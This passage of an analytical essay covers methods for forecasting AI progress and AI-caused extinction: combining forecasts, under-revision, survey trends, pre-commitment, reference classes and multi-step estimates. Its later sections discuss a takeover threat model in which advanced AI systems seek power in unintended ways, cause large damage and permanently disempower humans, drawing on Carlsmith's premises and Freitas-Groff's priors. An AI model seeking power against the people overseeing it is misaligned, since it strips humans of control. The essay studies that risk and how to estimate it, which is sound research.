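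The formula also assumes that people would say 50% if they had no evidence. If their common starting point is a different probability, the correction should push the forecast away from that one:

combined log-odds = n × average log-odds − (n − 1) × log-odds of the starting point

Suppose two people both start at 1%, and separate evidence raises each of them to 5%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by about 5.2, so together they justify a forecast of about 22%. The usual formula would combine the two forecasts into 0.3%, which is below the 1% they started from and almost 80 times too low.

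Both conditions are doubtful for extinction caused by AI. Many forecasters have read the same arguments and the same few published estimates, so *a* should probably be close to 1. They also don't agree on a starting point. The choice of *a* matters because extremizing a 5% forecast with *a* = 2 would lower the expected deaths from 400 million to about 22 million without any new evidence about AI.

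## Slow revision of one's own forecast and pre-commitment

A forecaster's own last number can also be an anchor. Someone who gave a 20% chance last year will probably start from 20% this year and ask how far the news should move it. If they stop adjusting too soon, the new figure will be too close to the old one. A recent trend can be an anchor too. If the best score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, has been rising by ten points a year, a forecaster may start by assuming another ten-point rise even when the pace has changed.

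Under-revision means changing a forecast less than the new evidence justifies. Starting from the old estimate is reasonable, because it summarises what the forecaster knew at the time, and Bayes' rule starts from it too. The psychologist Ward Edwards studied under-revision in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back. If eight are red and four are blue, the chance that this is the mostly red bag is 97%. Edwards reported that people typically said between 70% and 80%.

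Compression toward 50% could produce the same answers as under-revision, because the starting probability was 50%. A different starting probability would distinguish between them. If it were 10% and the evidence justified 50%, compression would leave the answer at 50%, whereas under-revision would give a lower answer, such as 30%.

Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler found, in experiments and in betting and financial markets, that people infer too little from strong evidence and too much from weak evidence. A forecaster could therefore revise too much after minor product launches and too little after the few results that matter.

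### Testing for predictable revisions

A well-formed probability for a fixed event should not change in a predictable direction. If you expect to say 40% next month, you have a reason to say 40% now. You can expect your estimate to change, but the possible rises and falls, weighted by how likely they are, should cancel out.

Suppose a forecaster's monthly estimates that AI will reach some milestone by 2030 are 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Four separate pieces of good news may have arrived, or one piece may have justified 60% straight away and the forecaster moved toward it ten points at a time. In the second case, anyone who knew the forecaster's habits could have predicted the later moves.

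A run of upward revisions is only weak evidence of under-revision. If each month's news is equally likely to move a sound estimate up or down by ten points, four rises in a row will happen one time in 16. A sound estimate that starts at 20% can have up to a one in three chance of ever reaching 60%, because the event should happen in 60% of the cases that reach that level but in only 20% of all cases.

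Hindsight makes such runs look more suspicious than they are. A forecast that starts at 20% must rise to 100% if the event happens, so anyone who studies only events that happened will find forecasts that rose. A fair test also includes events that didn't happen, and checks across many questions whether a rise in one period tends to be followed by another in the next. Under-revision makes successive changes go in the same direction, while overreaction makes them reverse. The questions also need to cover different subjects, because one surprising AI model can move many AI forecasts at once.

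Averages are harder to interpret, because a group median can drift slowly even when no member is anchored. In a 2020 study of professional economic forecasts, Pedro Bordalo and colleagues found that the average forecast typically moved too little after news, while individual forecasters typically moved too much. Each person sees only some of the news, so the average keeps moving as the rest of the group catches up.

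On short-run questions, practised forecasters seem to revise by about the right amount overall. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people in the Good Judgment Project. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate, and overconfidence was only about 3%. If under-revision had been widespread, confidence would have lagged behind accuracy. However, these forecasters had regular feedback, which nobody gets on questions about 2050.

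### Why a forecast date should drift later

A median arrival date should move later as time passes without the technology arriving. Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 55% by 2050. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, 90% of the original probability remains, and half of that falls by 2050. The median therefore moves from 2045 to 2050, even though the forecaster has learned only that the technology hasn't arrived.

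The chance of arrival by 2045 also falls, from 50% to 40/90, or about 44%. This doesn't break the rule against predictable changes, because there was also a 10% chance that the technology would arrive early and raise the probability to 100%. The average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 50%.

A forecast date that stays the same has in effect moved earlier, because it should have drifted later. If the date keeps moving earlier, there has been real news, forecasters previously under-reacted to old news, or different people are answering.

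### How forecasts of advanced AI have moved

Grace and colleagues give these combined dates for a 50% chance in three rounds of the AI Impacts survey:

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The HLMI date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. If researchers in 2016 had assumed the same chance of arrival every year and then learned nothing new, their date would have moved to 2067 by 2022, so the actual date of 2060 implies some news that pointed to earlier arrival. But the date for full automation moved 28 years later over the same period. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 now have later dates and three have earlier ones.

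The HLMI date then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts for the 32 tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average. Distant medians move easily, which makes this difference less surprising. If a forecaster's probability grows by one percentage point a year around the median, adding 13 points to the whole curve moves the median 13 years earlier.

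This series is a poor test of whether people anchor on their own forecasts, since each round surveys a new set of researchers. These researchers could have anchored on the published dates instead. The four publication venues added in 2023 don't explain the change, because their researchers held similar views to researchers from the original two.

On Metaculus, the median date for the stronger definition of general AI was 2040 when the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament closed in October 2022. It was April 2033 on a page that the Longterm Wiki saved on 26 February 2026. Later in 2026 it was 8 November 2030, with the middle half of the forecast running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median moved earlier, whereas without news we would expect it to drift later.

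The Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI has moved both earlier and later. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the median in 2023 was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. By 2026 the median had moved later, to September 2027. Some delay was inevitable once January 2026 was close and the question was still open. Metaculus also gains and loses forecasters, so neither series tracks a fixed group.

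LEAP, which follows the same people over time, asked in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040. On its scale, level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

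About 74% of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times stayed within one level of their first answer. This is weak evidence of anchoring, because one level is the distance from credit cards to electricity, and someone could change their mind considerably and still count as stable. A stronger test would use several waves to see whether people who raised their forecasts once tended to raise them again.

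### What happened on the questions with answers

The 2022 tournament asked about four measures of AI progress that now have known outcomes. Three were scores on benchmarks for mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcome:

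| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters underestimated it more. Experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1. But better language models drove much of the progress on all four, so the outcomes were not independent and the evidence is much weaker.

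These forecasters overestimated change in green technology, whereas simply staying too close to the present should have led them to underestimate it there too. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across the resolved questions as a whole, individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, so staying close to the last number would often have served them well.

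A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 may have anchored their revenue forecasts. The form gave the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as $4.7 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that the OpenAI part of the starting figure was four months old, and that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

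The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the old figure explains roughly half of the miss in proportional terms. The other half comes from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue only to double or triple. Even the half due to the old figure isn't purely anchoring, because someone who applied a reasonable multiple to that figure would also have forecast too low.

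The starting figures on the same form didn't keep every forecast low. Some respondents thought the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was still 55% when it had reached 71.7%. But the median forecast was 88%, higher than the outcome of 80.9%.

Trends seem a more likely anchor in LEAP's forecasts of the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. It was 1.5 hours when the question opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That implies a doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had found for 2019 to early 2025. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

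A doubling every four months would have given more than six hours by December. Benjamin Todd, a writer on the panel, forecast six. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

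Todd's halfway forecasts could come from anchoring on the old trend, but an unbiased forecaster might make the same ones. Someone who gives the two trends equal chances should forecast something between them and then move upward as the faster one continues, so in hindsight their revisions will all point the same way. Todd also names a plain error, thinking of progress in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large in log-odds as one from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark that has gained only two points may be about to gain many more.

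Forecasters were further off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations.

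Missing information probably explains part of this. LEAP panelists who gave high probabilities cited a news item that the others generally either dismissed or didn't mention. Some of the others may never have seen it, while those who dismissed it may have been anchored or had good reasons to doubt it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same news and comparing how much people revise their forecasts with how strong they say the evidence is.

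Forecasters' repeated misses in one direction are some evidence that they have revised their AI forecasts too little since 2022. But the misses mostly reflect one underlying fact, that progress sped up, and we can't tell from outcomes alone how much of this forecasters should have foreseen.

### Forms of pre-commitment

Pre-commitment means writing down an estimate, or what would change it, before seeing the evidence. The simplest form is recording a probability before reading an argument. The reader can then see how far the argument moved them, instead of misremembering their earlier estimate. The record also reveals predictable revisions. Someone who knows that a persuasive talk on AI risk always raises their estimate by ten points should either raise it before the talk or discount what they hear.

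In a stronger form of pre-commitment, the forecaster specifies in advance what evidence to look for and how far it should move the estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that by the end of 2032 an AI company will need no human researchers. As an indicator, they will check on 31 December 2027 whether an AI system has completed a certain set of month-long software projects unaided. They think the chance of this is 60% if the 2032 event will happen and 15% if it won't.

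The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, or 4. If the system succeeds, the forecaster multiplies their odds of 1 to 4 by 4, which gives even odds, or 50%. If it fails, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47, and the probability falls to about 10.5%.

These figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average out to the starting estimate. The forecaster's overall chance of seeing a success is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 15%, or 24%, so the expected later estimate is 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 10.5%, or 20%. If they had planned to say 50% after a success and stay at 20% after a failure, the average would be about 27%, and they would expect to become more worried. Writing down both revisions makes it harder to count a success as evidence while ignoring a failure.

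The ratio is a judgment that events can make obsolete. If the company had trained its system on those same projects, success would be weaker evidence than the forecaster assumed. The forecaster should then depart from the plan but, having written the ratio down, must explain why.

Adding indicators helps only if they provide new information. A second success with its own likelihood ratio of 4 would take the forecaster from 50% to 80%, but if it always accompanies the first, it should change nothing. Tetlock, Ezra Karger and Pavel Atanasov therefore recommend clusters of early-warning indicators that are closely related to the long-run outcome but only weakly related to one another.

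The estimates of 50% and 10.5% are conditional forecasts, meaning probabilities that apply only if something else happens. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional forecasts are harder to check than ordinary ones because only one of the conditions comes true, and nobody learns what would have happened under the other.

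Rosenberg and colleagues had the 22 people who disagreed about AI risk use conditional forecasts to look for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. Either the important evidence will arrive later, or the participants disagreed about things that no event before 2030 would settle. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published *Conditional Trees*, a follow-up case study on finding informative questions about AI risk.

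A forecaster can also set a review date in advance, so that they reconsider the estimate in quiet periods as well as after dramatic news. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, has had regular follow-ups in which the same group checks its predictions. One of these, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted speed. The tournament has a built-in review in 2030, when its next questions resolve. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and domain experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

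### Whether it works, and the risk of a new anchor

No experiment can yet show that pre-commitment makes forecasts for 2050 more accurate. The Good Judgment Project's experiments don't show whether it helps on short-run questions either, because Moore and colleagues compared training and teamwork and didn't assign any group to name its evidence in advance.

Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) asked people to judge male and female applicants for a job. Participants tended to shift their criteria to favour the applicant of the expected sex, but this discrimination disappeared when they committed to the criteria before learning who had applied. So pre-commitment can stop people from reinterpreting evidence to suit a conclusion. The experiment didn't test whether it makes predictions more accurate.

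Chiara Aina, Andrea Amelio and Katharina Brütt compared people who updated a probability after seeing a piece of information with people who said in advance how they would update. The second group strayed further from Bayes' rule. People seem to find it hard to judge evidence they haven't seen, so a likelihood ratio written in advance may be worse than one written after seeing the evidence, even if it is harder to skew toward a preferred conclusion.

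The main objection is that a recorded number itself becomes an anchor. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard found support for this in 1955, when they asked students to compare the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down their own judgments gave in to the group much less often. Holding firm made them more accurate because the group was wrong, but it would hurt a forecaster whose first estimate was wrong.

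But recording an estimate can also make people more willing to accept someone else's. Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick (2015) compared people who made their own estimate before receiving advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first ended up near it less often, apparently because they judged it more harshly.

A forecaster can reduce anchoring on an earlier forecast by keeping it out of sight on the review date until they have listed the new evidence and made a fresh estimate. They can then compare the two numbers and explain the difference. This keeps the old forecast on record, though someone who remembers it can still anchor on it. LEAP could measure this anchoring directly by showing a random half of its panelists their previous answers before they forecast again. If that half revised their forecasts less, LEAP could compare the two groups' accuracy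 on the next questions that resolve.

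## Reference classes, counter-arguments and breaking a forecast into steps

Forecasters who already have a number in mind can check it by finding out how often similar things have happened, looking for reasons why the number might be wrong, or splitting the event into steps and estimating each one. Looking up similar cases has the best record, mainly for construction projects and for political questions that close within months. Arguing against a number weakens anchoring in experiments and may make factual estimates slightly more accurate. Splitting a question helps people estimate some extreme quantities, but there is little evidence that it improves probability estimates.

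### Starting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar to the one being forecast. The forecaster chooses the class, uses how often the event happened in it as a starting estimate, and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the present case. Someone forecasting whether a new restaurant will last five years could start with the share of local restaurants that did, then raise the figure a little if the owner has run one before.

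Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view in 1993. Kahneman's example was a team he belonged to in Israel, which was writing a textbook and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. He asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that the others had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he gave his own, much shorter estimate, but had not thought to use it. The team took eight years to finish.

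In 2004 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg worked out corrections of this kind for the British Department for Transport. Half of past rail projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner whose estimate is £100 million should allow £140 million for an even chance of staying within budget, or £157 million for an 80% chance. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) compared the method with the usual forecasting techniques on data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and duration.

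Reference class forecasting suits construction because there are many finished projects, their costs are on record, and planners tend to err in the same direction. Earlier forecasts of AI progress could form a similar reference class. Since 2022 forecasters have mostly expected too little progress, but these errors come from a few years of unusually fast change, so they can't be used to reliably correct forecasts for 2050.

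In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to about 45 minutes of training or to none (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). Probability training taught people to consider reference classes, average several estimates, extend trends and avoid errors such as overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees, which split an event into branches. Participants then made forecasts on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The questions stayed open for an average of 102 days.

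The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone in the first year. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| When the forecast was made | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of the question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
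| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Probability training helped more than scenario training overall, and it helped again in the second year. The gain was modest, about 9% in a question's first week. We can't tell how much of it came from reference classes, because everyone with probability training also learned the other techniques. The benefit was not concentrated in a question's early days, when Mellers and colleagues suggested reference classes might help most, before team members have gathered much information. In the second year, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week.

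Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2022) analysed forecasters' written explanations and found that the best forecasters mentioned comparable past cases more often. This is only weak evidence that considering such cases improves forecasts, because good forecasters probably do many other things differently too.

### Which past cases resemble advanced AI

Humans have never gone extinct and no superhuman AI has existed, so any reference class for extinction caused by such a system is an analogy. Zachary Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected several and used them to calculate starting probabilities, or priors, that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) will cause human extinction by 2070. The table gives his figures for a period of 50 years:

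| Reference class | Lowest | Weighted mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| Incidents with existing AI systems | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2 in 10 billion | 2.3% | 58.5% |
| Past inventions that might have seemed threatening | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| Species faced with a newly intelligent or invasive species | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |

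The highest figures for species come from the spread of humans. About half of megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the starting probability is 50%. But other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, they have not caused any extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight great ape species gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 primate species gives 0.11%.

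Freitas-Groff also counted genera, the broader groups to which species belong. About 67% of megafauna genera died out, and dividing that by the four genera of great apes gives 17%. The same prehistoric extinctions can therefore support figures from 0.11% to 67%, depending on which animals count as intelligent and how they are grouped. Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so he also has to judge how much would happen in 50 years. He splits the weight between AI acting at the pace of a biological species and AI acting much faster because of its computing power.

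For inventions, Freitas-Groff counted past technologies that an observer might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did, but a starting probability of zero would treat extinction as impossible. He therefore used a standard statistical prior, under which the probability of extinction after n harmless inventions is

1 / (2n + 2)

Grouping inventions into ten broad categories gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%, while counting about 90 inventions separately gives about 0.5% from the same history.

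*Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that estimates of the threat from technology should start from zero, because that is the base rate for human extinction. Taken literally, this would mean the estimates could never rise, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a starting probability of zero.

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class, followed by known extinction threats. The average across his classes is about 3.75%, but the geometric mean, which gives tiny probabilities much more influence, is only 0.03%. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes produce priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. With eight billion people, that means between 800,000 and 1.3 billion expected deaths.

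Freitas-Groff recommends reference classes partly because people tend to anchor and adjust, and a class can at least start them near a sensible number. But different classes give different starting points, and even forecasters who adjust perfectly will then reach different forecasts. Suppose two forecasters agree on evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. If one starts from the 0.005% for known threats and the other from the 6.7% for species, they end at 0.05% and 42% respectively.

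Critics call the resulting dispute "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which class a high or low estimate depends on. In his data, only the fate of the megafauna supports an extinction probability of 50% or more.

In the comments under *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a reader proposed the other human species alive when *Homo sapiens* appeared as another reference class. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo* had died out because of us, a rate of just under 6%. He left the class out because the rate was so unclear, though it led him to give other species more weight. He also wrote that his final beliefs were higher than his priors.

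A forecaster can reduce the temptation to choose a convenient reference class by writing down the classes and their weights before looking up any frequencies. The choice is still subjective, but this stops it from depending on the frequencies.

### The argument that AI extinction has no usable class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no choice of reference class can make these estimates reliable. They think a class is useful to the extent that the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next toss. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can accept. Political events are harder to match with past cases, and extinction caused by AI is harder still. Narayanan and Kapoor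 argue that animal extinctions provide no evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, because physics connects an asteroid's size with the damage it would do. Nothing similar connects today's AI accidents with extinction. Freitas-Groff tried such an extrapolation from AI incidents and warned that it was very tenuous, because none of the statistical distributions he tested fitted the data.

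A forecaster's track record can't show which starting point is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the exact probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about 100 million with the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

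A product manager at Metaculus replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that many serious risks lack a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons, for example, have been used in only one war, yet it is still useful to ask how much a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea would raise the risk of their being used again. The reply also cites Metaculus forecasts of a Russian invasion of Ukraine. The community's probability was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, while published commentary was divided. Russia invaded on 24 February.

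This example shows that people can forecast a war even when there is no obvious set of past cases to compare it with. But those forecasters got fresh evidence every week and learned the outcome within months, and a single success can't show that their probabilities were well calibrated.

The better reply is that people who avoid numbers still make judgments about probability. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it is hard to be confident in that claim either. Policymakers have to act on some view of the danger, and naming a reference class lets other people criticise the basis for that view. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that AI differs from other subjects only in degree.

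This reply justifies using past cases to organise an argument, but not treating a frequency drawn from them as a measurement. A policymaker who uses Freitas-Groff's classes should look at the whole range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, because choosing one figure within it requires the judgment that the classes were meant to replace.

If no reference class seems convincing, forecasters may fall back on the last published number. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians from the 2022 tournament to become a powerful anchor. Later estimates could then move closer together even if nobody has learned anything new.

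### Arguing against one's own number

People without past cases to compare can still question an anchor by considering the opposite, which means listing reasons why a number might be wrong before giving a final estimate. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) tested this on 60 German car experts. They showed each expert a used car and suggested a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The average estimates of the two groups differed by about 1,040 marks, but by only about 350 marks when the researchers first asked for arguments against the suggested value. The anchoring index, which is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors, fell from about 0.47 to 0.16.

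Mussweiler's group based the method on selective accessibility, the theory that an anchor mainly brings supporting facts to mind. A search for opposing facts should then restore the balance. The theory has done poorly in later tests, but the method may work for a simpler reason. An expert looking for arguments against a price will think of rust or high mileage, which affect the car's value whatever the anchor was. The metastudy of anchoring also found a weaker effect when participants had help resisting it.

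Telling people to be fair reduces bias less than asking them to imagine the opposite result. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty to judge research on whether it deters murder. Asking them to be as unbiased as possible did little to stop them favouring research that agreed with them. The bias shrank when the researchers told people to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite.

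Asking for too many counter-arguments can backfire. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) found that people who tried to list ten ways a past event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that there were few alternatives. A forecaster who struggles to think of a tenth reason why a 5% risk estimate could be wrong might similarly conclude that it must be right.

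A forecaster also needs to consider arguments in both directions. Someone who starts at 5% and looks only for reasons why the risk is lower will probably lower the estimate, whatever the true risk is. They could first suppose that 5% is far too high and explain why, then do the same supposing it is far too low. If both explanations come equally easily, there may be no reason to change the estimate.

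Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) used a similar exercise to produce a second estimate. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. Some then assumed their first answer was wrong, considered which of their assumptions might have misled them, and made a new estimate from different assumptions. The average of their two answers was about 4% more accurate than the first. People who simply answered again gained almost nothing from averaging. Averaging the first answer with another person's helped more than either method.

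The average helps most when the two answers fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose an event happened in 1750 and a person guesses 1720 and then 1770. The errors are 30 and 20 years, but the average, 1745, is five years off. If the second guess had been 1730, the average would have been 25 years off, better than the first guess but worse than the second. Answers based on different assumptions are more likely to err in opposite directions.

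The evidence for this benefit is unsettled. Chris White and John Antonakis (2013) argued that the result depended on how Herzog and Hertwig measured accuracy. Averaging is also more complicated for small probabilities than for dates, because averaging percentages gives a different result from averaging log-odds. Someone who sees both results can easily pick the one closer to their first answer.

Nobody has shown that considering the opposite makes forecasts of events decades away more accurate. Participants in the 2022 tournament heard opposing arguments for four months but changed their forecasts little. Thinking of objections oneself may work better than hearing them from rivals, but the tournament did not compare the two.

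### Carlsmith's six premises

A forecaster can also break an event into steps, estimate the probability of each one assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply these probabilities. Carlsmith (2021) did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for the danger that AI systems will take power from humans by 2070. His argument concerns advanced systems that can make plans and understand how power would help carry them out.

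| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
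| This will grow until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result will be an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

The exact product of the premises' probabilities is 5.1%. Carlsmith warned that this number was unstable, and his own estimate ranged from 1% to 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about. Using low estimates for all the premises gave a total of about 1%, and using high estimates gave about 40%.

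In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 15% of its value, for instance from 40% to 46%, is enough to double the total, so a change of that size doesn't require a large shift on any one premise.

Multiplication can also magnify compression. Suppose an event needs six steps, each with a 95% chance given the earlier ones. The event then has about a 74% chance. With a centre of 50% and a g of 0.6, the compression formula turns each 95% into roughly 85%. A forecaster who reports 85% for each step gets about 38% for the event.

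When every step is unlikely, the error goes the other way, and breaking a forecast into steps makes it too high. If six steps each have a 5% probability, the probability of all six is about 1 in 64 million. Reporting each as 15% gives about 1 in 88,000, which is more than 700 times too high.

Carlsmith gave some premises probabilities above 50% and others below, so much of the distortion would cancel out. If he compressed all six with a g of 0.6, his underlying probabilities would be about 74%, 91%, 34%, 74%, 34% and 99%. Their product is 5.6%, barely higher than his published figure. Compression toward 50% is therefore a weak reason to think his total was much too low.

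### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that people can make almost anything seem unlikely by listing enough steps. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, which described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance was about 2%, but he won the nomination.

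A 2% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens, but the example shows how a chain of steps can go wrong. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be higher. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 95% chance of surviving each stage, and an 80% chance that he is weak, with a 40% chance of surviving each stage. His chance of surviving the first stage is 51%. Using 51% for all six stages gives a total of 1.8%, but the correct total is 15%, because his chance rises with each stage he survives and reaches 92% for the sixth.

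Carlsmith acknowledges that people may find it hard to imagine how much the earlier premises should change their view of the later ones. He also thinks they may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can give at most 35% to a chain of 10 premises and 12% to a chain of 20.

The conclusion can also be true when a premise is false. For example, scientists might build dangerous AI out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. Carlsmith therefore treats his total as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, and says he would probably add a percentage point or two.

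He defends the method by arguing that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to happen. A possible bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and some events do require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. He also rewrote it as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, whose probabilities total about 95%.

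These checks show that Carlsmith's numbers are consistent, but they are not independent evidence. He had tried to make the versions agree, and he says he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. A split-sample test would be more informative. Researchers could give one group the six-premise version and another the three-premise version, then compare the overall probabilities.

Nate Soares also used three premises in his review of Carlsmith's report, but gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. The much larger difference between Soares and Carlsmith comes from how likely they think the steps are. Forecasters can therefore disagree even when they use few steps, and a forecast with many steps doesn't have to be low if each step is likely enough.

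Superforecasters estimated Carlsmith's six premises in 2023. Their combined figures were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate for the whole argument was 1%. The two can differ because averaging people's answers before multiplying them can give a different result from multiplying first. If one person gives 90% to each of six steps and another gives 10%, their totals are 53% and one in a million, which average about 27%. Averaging their answers first gives 50% for each step and a total of 1.6%. Analysts should therefore multiply each person's answers before combining the results across people.

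### Counting routes as well as steps

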